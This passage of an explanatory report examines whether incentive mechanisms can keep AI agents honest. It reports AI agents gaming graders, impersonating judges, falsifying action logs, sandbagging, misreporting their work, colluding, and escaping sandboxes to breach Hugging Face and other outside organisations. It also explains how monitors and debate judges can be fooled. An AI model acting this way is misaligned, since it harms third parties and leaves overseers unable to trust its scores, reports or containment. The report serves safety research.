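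The debaters included four world champions. They chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000. The coaching let them practise against the AI system that had beaten them and see what it would have said in their place. In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to charity. An AI system raised the average donation by 21.3 pence, compared with 6.6 pence for professional canvassers.

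The AI systems' advantage seems to come mostly from how much they could write. They averaged 294 words per reply and answered almost instantly, whereas the debaters averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI systems to roughly the debaters' length and speed, the systems did no better than the coached debaters. These limits also cut the checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to about 12.

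Accuracy mattered much less. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and whether participants thought their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to the share of claims that were false. This is a problem for any mechanism that relies on an unaided person to notice falsehoods.

But these participants weren't judging a debate. Nobody argued the other side or pointed out false claims, and the participants had no particular reason to work out who was right. In a debate, Bob could refute the weakest of Alice's 37 claims. Irving and colleagues would tell the judge that one refuted claim is enough. Changing someone's opinion of a policy by 13 points is also very different from disabling their judgement. The experiments show no sign of anything like Dai's buffer overflow, though they didn't test for one.

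When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI systems' effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9. This is somewhat reassuring about Dai's fear of harmful ideas that spread, although repeated conversations might sustain the effect. It is less reassuring about verdicts, because an agent seeking a high score needs the judge to believe it only until she gives the score.

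### Training an agent against a weaker judge

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind tested whether an opponent protects the judge. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), an AI judge supplies the reward. Reward hacking happens when the agent learns to exploit the judge's mistakes instead of getting better at the task.

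They trained a model on competition-style mathematics problems, with a smaller model as the judge. The judge could solve only about two-thirds of the problems, never saw the correct answers and didn't change during training. In the ordinary version, Alice wrote a solution and the judge decided whether her final answer was right. In the debate version, the judge also read a critique by Bob. The judge voted eight times. If six votes went to Alice, she received 0.75 and Bob received 0.25.

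| Training method | Best accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Alice alone | 72.6% |
| Alice and Bob in debate | 74.7% |
| Alice alone, rewarded for correct answers | 77.3% |

Debate therefore closed about 45% of the gap between training on the judge's opinion and training on the correct answers. More importantly, when Alice trained alone, her accuracy peaked and then fell while her rewards kept rising, but with Bob as her opponent, her accuracy stayed near its peak. On a task with no answer key, developers wouldn't know when accuracy had peaked, so they couldn't stop training then.

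When Alice trained alone, she learned to add comments to her solutions that impersonated the judge or Bob. About 90% of her solutions contained such comments 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by 60%. Meanwhile, the judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. Nobody had designed the experiment to invite this trick, but the rules let Alice submit any text, and she found text that affected the judge without solving the problem.

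The impersonation disappeared when Bob was there to criticise her, but Bob also exploited the judge. In early trials with no word limit, he wrote longer and longer critiques and soon won almost every time, because the judge was biased towards long answers. Kenton and colleagues prevented this by penalising critiques over a limit of between 50 and 150 words. They think debate training will probably lead to judge hacking unless developers restrict the players in some way.

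They also weakened the judge by not letting it reason before it answered. Bob then invented quotations and falsely claimed that Alice had misread the question, and the judge often believed him. When Alice was allowed to reply, her accuracy returned almost to its level with the stronger judge, though she also resorted to capital letters and accusations.

Another result casts some doubt on the assumption that truth has the advantage. Kenton and colleagues trained Bob separately, with access to the correct answers and a reward for convincing the judge of the right verdict. Bob improved slowly, despite having learned in a different test to recognise correct solutions quite accurately. Kenton and colleagues suspect that the judge was too hard to sway or too inconsistent for Bob to learn from.

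Kenton and colleagues also discuss a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues, in which debate training improved accuracy but the critic increasingly fooled the judge with spurious objections. That experiment used easier problems, which the model could mostly solve before training, but Kenton and colleagues don't have a detailed explanation of why debate protected the judge in their own experiment. So it isn't yet clear how reliably an opponent protects a judge. Mathematics is also a favourable setting, because each answer is either right or wrong. A persuasive agent can mislead a judge more easily on questions about values, and a human judge may have different weaknesses from an AI judge.

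### What the theory assumes about judges

Recent theory has improved what an honest debater can do but has mostly not addressed the judge. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) notes that the original theory required the honest agent to simulate an AI system for an exponential number of steps. The paper presents debates in which the honest agent needs only a polynomial number of steps, even if the dishonest agent can use exponentially more.

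In some debates, a dishonest agent can win by hiding its error where nobody can find it. Suppose Alice claims an enormous number is prime. She divides the range of possible factors into ten parts and claims none of them contains a factor. Both agents can see from a quick test that the number isn't prime, so Bob knows at least one of her ten claims is wrong. But to say which, he would have to find a factor, which could take an infeasible amount of computing.

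*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, by Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), has Bob give a probability for each of Alice's claims instead of choosing one to attack. If he knows only that one of the ten is false, he can say that each is 90% likely to be true. Alice gains only if she can identify a probability that is too high or too low, and she doesn't know which claim is false either.

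Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest Bob can avoid losing on average with computing effort comparable to Alice's. An honest Alice can win if her argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of her claims change the conclusion only slightly. A July 2026 revision corrected an error in an earlier version's definition of stability. If no stable argument exists, the debate rejects her answer even though it is true.

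The theorem treats human judgement as an oracle, a function that returns a fixed answer to each question. It assumes that agents cannot change an answer by tiring, flattering or frightening the judge. The proof therefore does not cover mind hacks, just as the second-price theorem does not cover bribing the auctioneer. The oracle's answers also define what is correct, so if people consistently misjudge a question, their mistaken answer counts as correct in the proof.

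A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) outline one for a hypothetical AI system that does research inside an AI company and is trained through debates with simulated human judges. Their argument explicitly assumes limits on people's systematic errors and on how far the simulation systematically departs from real human judgement.

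They worry less about random errors, which should average out during training. If Mina accepts a random 1% of false answers, lying rarely works. If she accepts every false answer that uses impressive statistics, the agent can learn to use them and win every time.

Developers could look for systematic errors by running trial debates on mathematical questions and comparing the verdicts with the correct answers. But Buhl and colleagues note that judges who do well in mathematics may do worse elsewhere, and may have biases nobody thinks to test for. A capable simulated judge might also deliberately misrepresent human judgement, perhaps to help the system it is judging. Buhl and colleagues expect reliable human input to be one of the hardest parts of the case to establish.

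UK AISI's Alignment Team lists the possibility of "reliable ways to 'jailbreak' humans" among the open problems for debate. One of its ideas is to assume that judges are wrong on some small, unknown fraction of questions, and to have the debate report uncertainty whenever that many errors could change the result. Suppose a conclusion depends on a majority of 20 human judgements, and two might be wrong. A result of 15 to 5 would stand, because changing two votes would still leave a majority of 13 to 7. A result of 11 to 9 could flip, so the debate would report uncertainty.

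This would help with blind spots even if nobody knew where they were. It would help less with a 20-step argument in which every step has to be right, since one mistake could overturn the conclusion. It also doesn't cover a successful mind hack, which might make all of Mina's later judgements wrong.

### What protection costs

The best evidence is for keeping messages short. Limiting the length and speed of the AI systems' messages removed their lead over the coached debaters, and limiting Bob's critiques stopped him from overwhelming the judge. But Kenton and colleagues point out that a critic with 150 words may be unable to explain a subtle error. Even with these limits, the AI systems were about as persuasive as well-prepared champion debaters.

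Irving and colleagues suggest taking a majority vote among several judges. If each of five judges has an independent 20% chance of falling for a lie, the chance that at least three do is about 6%. If the lie fools either all of them or none, the chance remains 20%. In Kenton and colleagues' experiment, all eight votes came from the same model, and Alice still exploited it when she trained alone. A panel of people with different backgrounds might share fewer weaknesses, but some biases are nearly universal.

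AI judges are much cheaper than people, and developers can reset them after each debate so that one successful attack doesn't affect the next verdict. However, an agent can practise against a fixed AI judge throughout its training, as Alice did. Changing the judge regularly would make this harder, but the developers would have to check each new judge. An AI judge may also have its own interests, like Bergemann and colleagues' biased monitor, which could gain by cooperating with the agent it monitored.

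Irving and colleagues also suggest asking judges for their opinion after each statement. If Mina still changes her mind with every message near the end, the debate hasn't settled anything and developers shouldn't train on her verdict. Irving and colleagues hope that early attempts at mind hacking would show up as suspicious patterns, such as an agent that starts to win whenever it goes first. Looking for these patterns wouldn't help if the first successful attack persuaded somebody to release the agent.

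### People outside the debate

These protections all apply to judges, but a mechanism also depends on the engineers and managers who run it. Buhl and colleagues' proposal includes a version of the AI system that advises the company's researchers. This version can't run code, so it affects the world mainly through persuasion. They list the risks that it might blackmail researchers, mislead them or persuade them to give it more access, but leave the detailed case against these risks to a separate argument. The company would record and monitor the conversations, and the proposal assumes that the system isn't extremely superhuman.

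Engineers who work with an AI assistant all day are in some ways closer to the participants in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments than debate judges are, because the assistant can write long replies instantly and no opponent checks its claims. Unlike those participants, engineers are professionals who may know that the assistant could be misaligned, which should make them more careful. But they also talk to it far more often, and they may come to trust it because its advice is usually good.

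A company could require two people to approve any increase in an agent's access, and forbid both from discussing the request with the agent. This would make it harder for the agent to persuade them directly. But they would probably have to rely on a colleague who works with the agent every day to explain why it needs the access, and the agent could persuade that colleague instead.

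## What current AI systems do when they can change the test instead of passing it

An agent that writes and runs code may be able to attack the software that grades or confines it, so it doesn't always need to persuade anyone. Supporters and critics of incentive mechanisms disagree about whether current systems already do this or whether it is a distant worry. Researchers began measuring it in controlled tests in 2025. In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AISI also discovered it by accident, when agents under test targeted real people and organisations.

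### A chess board the players could edit

In 2025 Bondarenko, Volk and colleagues at Palisade Research had language models play a losing game against Stockfish, a very strong chess program. The models could change files on the computer that ran the game. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) recounts that in a substantial fraction of trials, OpenAI's o1-preview and o3 and DeepSeek's R1 edited the game's files instead of losing. These are reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are not reasoning models, tried this only after an explicit hint that normal play wouldn't succeed.

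The designed game allowed only legal chess moves, but the models could run any command that the computer accepted. A human player can't move a rook diagonally because the opponent would object. In this test, a file stored the position, so a model that could write to the file could put its pieces anywhere.

The study is good evidence that some models, without being prompted, look for options outside the game when they can't win inside it. It can't show how often models face that choice in ordinary work, because the experimenters deliberately made honest play a losing strategy. Some models may also have treated the game as a puzzle in which any solution counts.

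*Quickly assessing reward hacking-like behavior in LLMs* reports a separate test of five models, using adapted versions of the chess scenario and several others. o3 cheated by far the most, often even when its instructions forbade it, and o1-preview came second. Claude Opus 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet cheated less than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Another AI model judged what counted as cheating, so the ranking is rough, but it suggests that models differ considerably in how much they cheat.

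### Cheating on programming tests

METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do on their own, found similar behaviour in tests that nobody had built as traps. Its report *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) concentrates on o3. In one task, o3 had to write a fast program, which the scorer timed and checked against a correct answer. The program returned the answer that the scorer had already computed and interfered with the timing, so it seemed to run almost infinitely fast. In another task, o3 replaced the grading routine with one that always gave a perfect score.

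METR caught o3 cheating in 0.7% of its runs on HCAST, a large set of software tasks. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, cheating was more than 43 times as common, which works out at about 30%. On one RE-Bench task, o3 cheated every time. METR suspects the rate was higher on RE-Bench partly because o3 could read the whole scoring program, which made it easier to bypass and may have given o3 the idea. RE-Bench tasks may also be harder.

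If METR's first guess is right, it points to a problem for incentive mechanisms, which have to reveal their rules to work. Carla bids honestly because she knows how the auction sets the price, and an AI agent needs to know what earns a reward before the reward can guide it. But a description of the rules is much safer to share than the program that applies them, especially if the agent can edit that program.

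o3 often seemed to know that it was cheating. METR asked it ten times whether its plan for the timed program fitted the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. (On some other tasks it reliably thought its cheating was fine.) METR also tried adding instructions to one task, with 20 runs for each wording. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) gives the rate of cheating as 80% with the original prompt and 95% when the prompt asked for methods "the task's designer likely intended". That is a difference of only three runs, so it doesn't show that the request made things worse, but the request clearly didn't solve the problem. When the prompt described the task as helping scientists with real-world research, o3 still cheated in 14 of 20 runs, though METR thinks the model may have seen through the story.

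METR also pays people to attempt its tasks, and pays more for higher scores. It knows of only one person who cheated the way the models did. However, people had simpler ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late, and a few used them.

Nobody paid o3 for high scores on METR's tests. METR thinks that o3 learned to cheat during training, where high scores did bring reward, and carried the behaviour over. So these tests can't show how an agent would respond to a real offer of payment for good behaviour, but they do provide some evidence about training, which is itself an incentive mechanism. Training rewards whatever the scoring program accepts, so it also rewards any cheating that the program misses.

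Later work supports this explanation. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) tested models from all the leading AI companies and found that reinforcement learning for reasoning substantially increased this kind of cheating, as did letting a model reason for longer. Standard countermeasures applied during use didn't fully eliminate it. The researchers couldn't see how the companies trained their models, so they don't know whether training taught particular tricks or a general style of reasoning that leads to them. In most of the tests, at least one model rarely cheated, which suggests that a good model can avoid cheating. Still, The Next Web's *UK testers catch OpenAI and Anthropic agents misbehaving in the lab* mentions that every frontier model AISI had recently tested for cheating had cheated.

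METR warns that penalising cheating during training also rewards cheating that the monitor can't see. In the auction, a fine deters only the frauds that the inspector is likely to catch, and Carla can switch to another kind. METR's own checks missed some cheating. It searched an earlier model's runs by reading the highest-scoring ones and by having an AI model look for cheating. The two methods found five cases in total, but only two cases were found by both.

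METR would rather fix the scoring program whenever someone finds a flaw in it. This removes the agent's opportunity to cheat but not its incentive, like blocking the email agent's send function. It works only if someone notices the flaw. In 2025 that was often easy, because o3 openly described what it was doing and its programs usually failed in obvious ways. METR therefore considered the cheating fairly harmless in itself.

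### Whether cheating responds to incentives

Changing the payoffs won't stop a model that cheats out of habit. In *Why Do Models Task Game?*, Singh, Nanda and Rajamanoharan (2026) tested whether models cheat out of habit. They define task gaming as actions that look like completing a task but don't complete it, such as writing a program that recognises the test questions and returns memorised answers.

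Most of the experiments used DeepSeek v4 Pro. In the most realistic one, the model had to make a charting program draw a page in under 150 milliseconds without changing how the charts looked. Most models succeed in about one attempt in three. The model was supposed to mark the work as ready if it succeeded, and otherwise undo its changes and leave the work as a draft. The automatic check that normally enforces both requirements was broken, and the model could read a notice saying so.

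In one run, the model cut the time from 267 to 224 milliseconds without changing the charts. It then found a shortcut that took 143 milliseconds, but only 7.7% of the output still matched. It noted several times that the automatic checks wouldn't detect the mismatch. At first it decided not to exploit this, and it twice undid changes that altered the charts. After more than a hundred steps, it used the shortcut, marked the work as ready and wrote a summary that didn't mention the altered charts.

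This behaviour occurred in 2 of 77 runs. Singh and colleagues use it to show that such cheating can happen, and make no claim about how much cheating works this way. But they found that the model's cheating depended on its beliefs about who was checking, how good the grader was and whether partial success would earn points. A crude habit wouldn't respond to such beliefs. This is mildly encouraging for mechanism designers, because they can change those things.

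*Separating cheating and aversion in task gaming*, a follow-up, varied how hard a task seemed. When the task seemed harder, the model gave up earlier, often without attempting it at all, but didn't detectably cheat more. Telling the model that partial progress could earn credit turned many of the abandoned runs into genuine attempts. None of these attempts completed the task, and cheating didn't increase. The credit was only promised in the prompt, so this is again evidence about how a model responds to a description of an incentive.

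Other findings fit less well with an agent weighing costs and benefits. Some models kept improving a program after being told that the job was closed and needed no more work. DeepSeek's model sometimes used optimistic rough calculations to conclude that it might have succeeded. When models misreported their work, their written reasoning often contained no plan to deceive, only an intention to summarise what they had done. A penalty for deliberate dishonesty may do little to deter an agent that doesn't represent its actions as dishonest.

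### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was running tens of thousands of AI agents on ExploitGym, a test of whether an agent can break into a program through a known flaw. An agent proves it has succeeded by retrieving a secret string called a flag. Under the rules of the designed game, each agent would work alone and without internet access, use only the flaw it had been told about, and submit its flag to an automatic scorer. It could install software from a server inside the company.

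METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what happened between 8 and 13 July. The agents were assumed to have no contact with one another, but they first found that they could leave messages on the software server, and about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Agents also escaped their isolation by reaching the internet through the same server. About 700 agents then took part in breaking into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets and had no part in the test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that they ran their own commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained some private data.

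About 95% of the agents involved were copies of an internal research model, which OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* calls a prototype that the company never intended to release. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model, with its filters against hacking switched off for the test.

The agents didn't need Hugging Face to get their flags, because within hours of setting up the message board they had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task without breaking into anything. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that the scorer would check a log of their actions and reject any flag they hadn't obtained through the intended flaw. So they looked for ways to deceive the scorer, and some hoped that Hugging Face held information about how the scorer worked.

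METR had AI agents classify the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. An agent could have several motives:

| What the agent was looking for or responding to | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or logs of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared passwords or computing resources | 66 |
| Anything useful that might turn up | 44 |
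| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| A way to reset the program under attack | 25 |
| A chance to help other agents | 21 |

METR didn't have time to check these labels in detail, but the main finding agrees with OpenAI's account. According to OpenAI, the agents had also misunderstood the scoring. OpenAI's version of the test never checked how an agent had obtained its flag. An agent could have submitted the calculated flag on the first day and received full marks, so the attack on Hugging Face earned no extra marks.

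### Why honest work lost out

Carla responded to the inspector by paying his assistant to lose the files. The agents also believed an inspector would reject a flag they had calculated. This belief stopped many of them from submitting one, but they then tried to beat the inspection instead of returning to honest work.

Many of the tasks unintentionally had no honest solution. ExploitGym estimates that 30–40% of its programs can't be broken into through the specified flaw. An agent given one of these tasks gains nothing by complying, so C in the earlier formula is zero. If it also has nothing to lose by cheating, L is zero too, and so is the threshold (C + L)/(G + L). Any chance of fooling the scorer then makes cheating worthwhile.

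Before the incident, 198 of the 898 tasks (about 22%) had never been solved by any OpenAI model. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. In the follow-up to Singh and colleagues' work, a model facing a daunting task tended to give up. OpenAI's agents rarely did, and some tried riskier things the longer they reasoned.

OpenAI is now training its models with graders that reward an agent for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. In the formula, this raises C, but it's hard to know how large the reward should be. Suppose a flag is worth 1 to an agent, reporting that a task is impossible is worth r, and a cheat has a 5% chance of working. The agent prefers an honest report to the cheat if r is above 0.05. But if the grader can't distinguish impossible tasks from very hard ones, the agent also prefers to call a task impossible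 whenever its chance of solving it is below r. Setting r at 0.3 would deter cheating by a wide margin, but the agent would give up on every task it had less than a 30% chance of solving. A grader that could identify impossible tasks would avoid this trade-off, but METR points out that it isn't always easy to determine whether a task is impossible.

OpenAI also found that in one earlier training run, agents increasingly searched for hidden files and evaluation code and tested the limits of their tools, and that training then reinforced this behaviour. In one case, an agent that had to recreate a piece of software broke into the testing system, copied the original and received a high reward. Much of the agents' behaviour in July therefore looks like a response to incentives that OpenAI did not mean to create.

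### Agents that helped one another for nothing

The agents' dealings with each other are harder to explain by self-interest. Some volunteered for experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks but might teach the others something about the scorer. Coordinating agents recruited volunteers that were almost out of time, and sometimes pressured them. They could argue that a volunteer had little to lose, because an agent that had already seen a calculated flag expected the scorer to fail it anyway. METR found very little explicit trading of favours and noticed no agents that accepted help while working only for themselves.

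This matters for mechanisms that set AI agents against each other. In the peer-scoring example, two agents could agree always to report "high", but either could gain by breaking the agreement. That incentive won't keep agents honest if they help each other without being rewarded for it. OpenAI suspects that this habit came from training in which it lets agents share work on a single task.

The agents also began to develop ways to trust one another. At least 19 posted cryptographic keys, which let others check who had written a message, and they sent 429 signed messages. The system was immature, and one agent acted on a signed instruction without checking the signature. OpenAI also describes agents that got in each other's way and ignored requests to stop. Even so, this collusion arose within days, among agents that weren't supposed to know the others existed.

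Agents also learned to falsify the record of their own actions. At least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts contained a faked entry. The faked entries that METR found were small tests, and the agents' stated purpose was to fool the scorer, not people. But faked records would undermine any arrangement that pays an agent later for what it did earlier, such as Redwood Research's proposed deals with early schemers.

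A few agents refused to join the attack once they saw what was going on. One agent asked the others whether it could email a researcher for access to a dataset, and another vetoed the idea as manipulation. But far more agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and carried on. In all of the transcripts, METR found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none of them did.

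*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* is based on six days at OpenAI by two METR staff members and a Redwood Research employee on contract to METR. They relied on copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to read most of the material. They couldn't question the research model, and their remit didn't include how training had produced the behaviour. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, though METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions except where the report notes it. One commenter called the terms of access extremely restrictive and wanted the kind of independence that air accident investigators have.

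### Tests that reached real people

Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* notes Anthropic's disclosure at the end of July that its own models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* dates the earliest of these tests to April. Because isolation failed through a set-up mistake, the breaches show what the models will do to a target they can reach, but they are much weaker evidence of whether the models would have tried to escape from a properly sealed test.

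AISI's *Incident Report* explains that it tests models under "deliberately permissive conditions", with open internet access and some safety filters switched off, to see what they could do in the wrong hands. AISI assumed that agents working on a fictional hacking exercise would stay within its permitted scope, but some of them turned to people and organisations outside it.

Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that AISI found 19 actions outside the intended scope in 122 runs with seven models. All 19 occurred in 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 and GPT-5.6 Sol for two. In the worst case, an agent wrote malicious code and invented online identities to persuade a volunteer software maintainer to accept it. The volunteer refused, and AISI found no evidence that anyone was harmed.

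This agent tried to get past a human guard and failed, which slightly favours human guards. But it both attacked software and tried to persuade an operator, although nobody had told it to deceive anyone. AISI's technical paper, quoted by Willison (2026), describes the targets as "what were, in practice, real people and organisations", which leaves open whether an agent thought they were part of the exercise. If it did, the case is weaker evidence that agents knowingly harm outsiders, but it is no less worrying for a designer, who needs the agent to stay within the game regardless of where the agent thinks the game ends.

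Accidents like these are a poor basis for comparing models because nobody designed them as a comparison. Running the same scenario many times in a simulation would give better evidence and put no real people at risk. But the results could still mix a model's willingness to attack with its ability to succeed. Suppose an older model attempts an attack in half of its runs and one attempt in ten succeeds, so 5% of its runs end in a completed attack. A newer model that tries as often but succeeds in half of its attempts would reach 25%. Incentives might reduce the number of attempts, but a designer can't tell from the completed attacks alone how many attempts there were.

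### Badly built tests or agents that leave the game

Defenders of incentive mechanisms can answer that these tests were poorly protected, that the agents went outside the game to complete their assigned tasks, and that people found and stopped them. Each point is partly right.

OpenAI ran these tests without the safeguards it applies to its public products. It later found that the instructions and controls used in the ChatGPT product could cut the rate at which a model tries to compromise the infrastructure during ExploitGym by more than a hundredfold. It also says that its current system for monitoring agents' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. That is a strong result, but OpenAI obtained it by running the monitor on an incident it had already studied. The agents also seemed to assume that the scorer wouldn't read their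 reasoning, and a monitor may be less effective against agents that expect their reasoning to be read.

Even a hundredfold reduction may not be enough for a large group of agents. Suppose 3% of 20,000 agents, or 600, would attack the infrastructure. Cutting that rate a hundredfold would still leave six. In July a single agent found the Hugging Face passwords and posted them for everyone, and hundreds of others then used its discoveries. Most of the agents OpenAI launched took no part in the attack, but most of those never found the message board. Of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined in. The low overall rate therefore seems to reflect a lack of opportunity more than a reluctance to attack.

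The second part of the answer, that the agents were only pursuing their tasks, is reassuring about their ambitions but gives a mechanism designer little comfort. METR found only rare and weak signs of agents trying to hide from people, and nothing in the incident suggests that they wanted power for its own sake, although some did drift away from their tasks and pursue access that might be useful to the group. But the standard theory already assumes that participants want whatever the mechanism awards. An agent that attacks a scorer because it wants a high score is the case the objection describes, just like Carla bribing the clerk because she wants the painting.

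People were slow to find the problem. An internal OpenAI team saw message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) also reports missed signals. When the agents' traffic crashed the software server on 4 July, OpenAI's security staff rebuilt it, which happened to wipe the message board. They restarted the tests without understanding what the agents were doing, and by 8 July there was a new board. Most of the agents in the attack stopped at once early on 12 July, and METR doesn't know why. Hugging Face cut off the rest on 13 July. OpenAI's own alert came on 19 July, the same day that agents gained administrator access to one of its research clusters.

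AISI did better. CIR Magazine's *AI agents cross test boundaries in govt assessment* reports that AISI contained its incident within about an hour of noticing unusual data transfers on 28 July. The activity had begun on 25 July.

Better engineering would have prevented much of this, as the second reading holds, but moves outside the game are already a problem. Before the attack on Hugging Face, METR had examined the most capable internal models at four AI companies. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises its conclusion that agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which they would run without people knowing. The events of July make that conclusion easier to believe.

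The agents' moves in July also weaken the case for relying on the limits of early systems. That case covered agents whose moves outside the game were few, weak or detectable. The July moves were neither few nor weak, so a developer who wanted to use such agents safely would have to depend on detecting what they do outside the game. OpenAI had tested and approved its sandbox, the sealed environment in which the agents ran, but they escaped through flaws nobody had known about.

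## Whether an agent's limits can be measured, and for how long they last

A developer who plans to use incentive mechanisms only on AI systems too limited to beat them has to know where those limits lie. In the framework of Bergemann and colleagues, an agent can hide an ability but can't fake one, which helps explain why its limits are hard to measure. If Mina's shop agent breaks into a test server, it can break into servers like that one. If it fails, it may lack the skill, or it may be sandbagging, which means failing on purpose. A passed test therefore shows that an agent has an ability, but a mechanism designer needs to know which abilities it lacks, and a failed test doesn't establish that.

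### When looking weak pays

Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI have policies that require stronger safeguards for models with more dangerous abilities. Bergemann and colleagues treat such a policy as a mechanism in which the test score is the agent's report about itself. They work out which policy is best if the agent chooses its score.

Suppose Mina lets an agent decide how much to spend on stock. The right amount, θ, is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1 (in thousands), and only the agent can see it. An agent with bias b prefers to spend θ + b, but Mina can cap its spending.

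For an agent with a bias of 0.3, the best cap is 0.7. The cap makes no difference when θ is below 0.4, because the agent wants to spend less than 0.7. When θ is above 0.4, the agent spends exactly 0.7, which is also the average of θ over that range. In general, the best cap is 1 − b, so a more biased agent should get a tighter cap.

Now suppose Mina has either a weaker agent, which can't spend more than 0.8, or a stronger one, which can spend up to 1:

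| | Weaker agent's bias | Stronger agent's bias | Best cap for the weaker | Best cap for the stronger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger agents are less biased | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Stronger agents are more biased | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.7 |

If stronger agents are less biased, the stronger agent shows what it can do to earn the looser cap. The weaker agent would like the same cap but can't pass the test. Mina does as well as if she had known everything from the start.

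If stronger agents are more biased, the stronger agent fails the test on purpose and gets a cap of 0.8 instead of 0.7. Bergemann and colleagues prove that asking is then useless, and that Mina does best by setting the same cap for every agent. If the two agents are equally likely, that cap is about 0.78.

Mina's average squared error is 0.0332 with the common cap, only slightly higher than the 0.0320 she would get if she could tell the agents apart. So a fixed set of permissions can be a decent substitute for measurement. But the example assumes that Mina knows how bias changes with capability, and that no agent can get around the cap.

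The companies' policies tighten the rules as measured ability rises. That is sensible if stronger models are more dangerous, but it gives a model that understands the policy a reason to score badly.

### Models that recognise a test

To sandbag only when it matters, a model has to tell tests from real use. Bergemann and colleagues cite Needham and colleagues (2025), who found that leading models can do this well above chance. They also cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 5 can tell the difference when asked, though in more realistic tests it rarely mentions believing that it is being tested. In other experiments they cite, models underperformed after researchers told them that a high score would lead to restrictions.

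These findings show that models can sandbag, but not how often they do so without a prompt that spells out the consequences.

Tests can also lose their value without any model planning to evade them. Suppose a company tries ten versions of a model and retrains every version it catches misbehaving. A version that misbehaves only in situations the tests don't cover won't be retrained. If the company repeats this often enough, it ends up with models that pass its tests but may still misbehave elsewhere.

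Researchers have some ways to bring out a model's hidden abilities, such as adding a little random noise to its internals or training it directly on the task. Bergemann and colleagues cite work on both methods, but also cite evidence that a model can resist the training by never trying the approach that would reveal its skill.

### Three measurements of one model

METR (2026) had a different problem with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated on so many tasks that its score depended on how METR counted the cheating.

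METR's main measure is the 50% time horizon. It times skilled people on a set of software tasks, then estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. The estimates for Sol were:

| How METR counted cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (its usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
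| As successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

METR doesn't consider any of these a robust measurement. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* points out that the highest is nearly seven weeks of full-time work. The lowest puts Sol roughly level with the older Claude Opus 4.6.

The lowest figure describes only what Sol did within the rules, so it leaves out what Sol can do outside them, which is what a mechanism designer worries about. The highest figure isn't right either, because a model that tricks the scorer on a 300-hour task has shown only that it can trick that scorer, not that it can do 300 hours of work.

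Even a precise 50% horizon wouldn't settle whether an agent will comply. In an earlier example with a prize of 1,000, the agent complied only if its chance of beating the mechanism was below about 5%. Suppose Mina's defences would take a skilled person 2,000 hours to defeat, and the agent's odds of success fall by a factor of four each time a task gets five times longer. Its chance of beating the defences is then about 1% if its horizon is 11.3 hours, about 5% if it is 71 hours, and 15% if it is 270 hours. Mina can't tell from METR's results whether this agent would comply.

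METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the tasks METR was then using. It also explains that a time horizon isn't a sharp limit. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

In November 2026 METR published results from a new set of tasks, some far longer and more open-ended. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) concludes that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), summarising an MIT Technology Review report, the models were weaker at tasks that require judgement than at coding. METR's staff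 thought none of the tests the models designed were useful, and the models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

This weakness is only partly reassuring. Models have improved fastest at tasks where a computer can check success, such as breaking into a server or fooling a scoring program. Getting a rule changed takes more judgement, so agents may get better at some ways of acting outside the game faster than at others.

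### How fast the limits move

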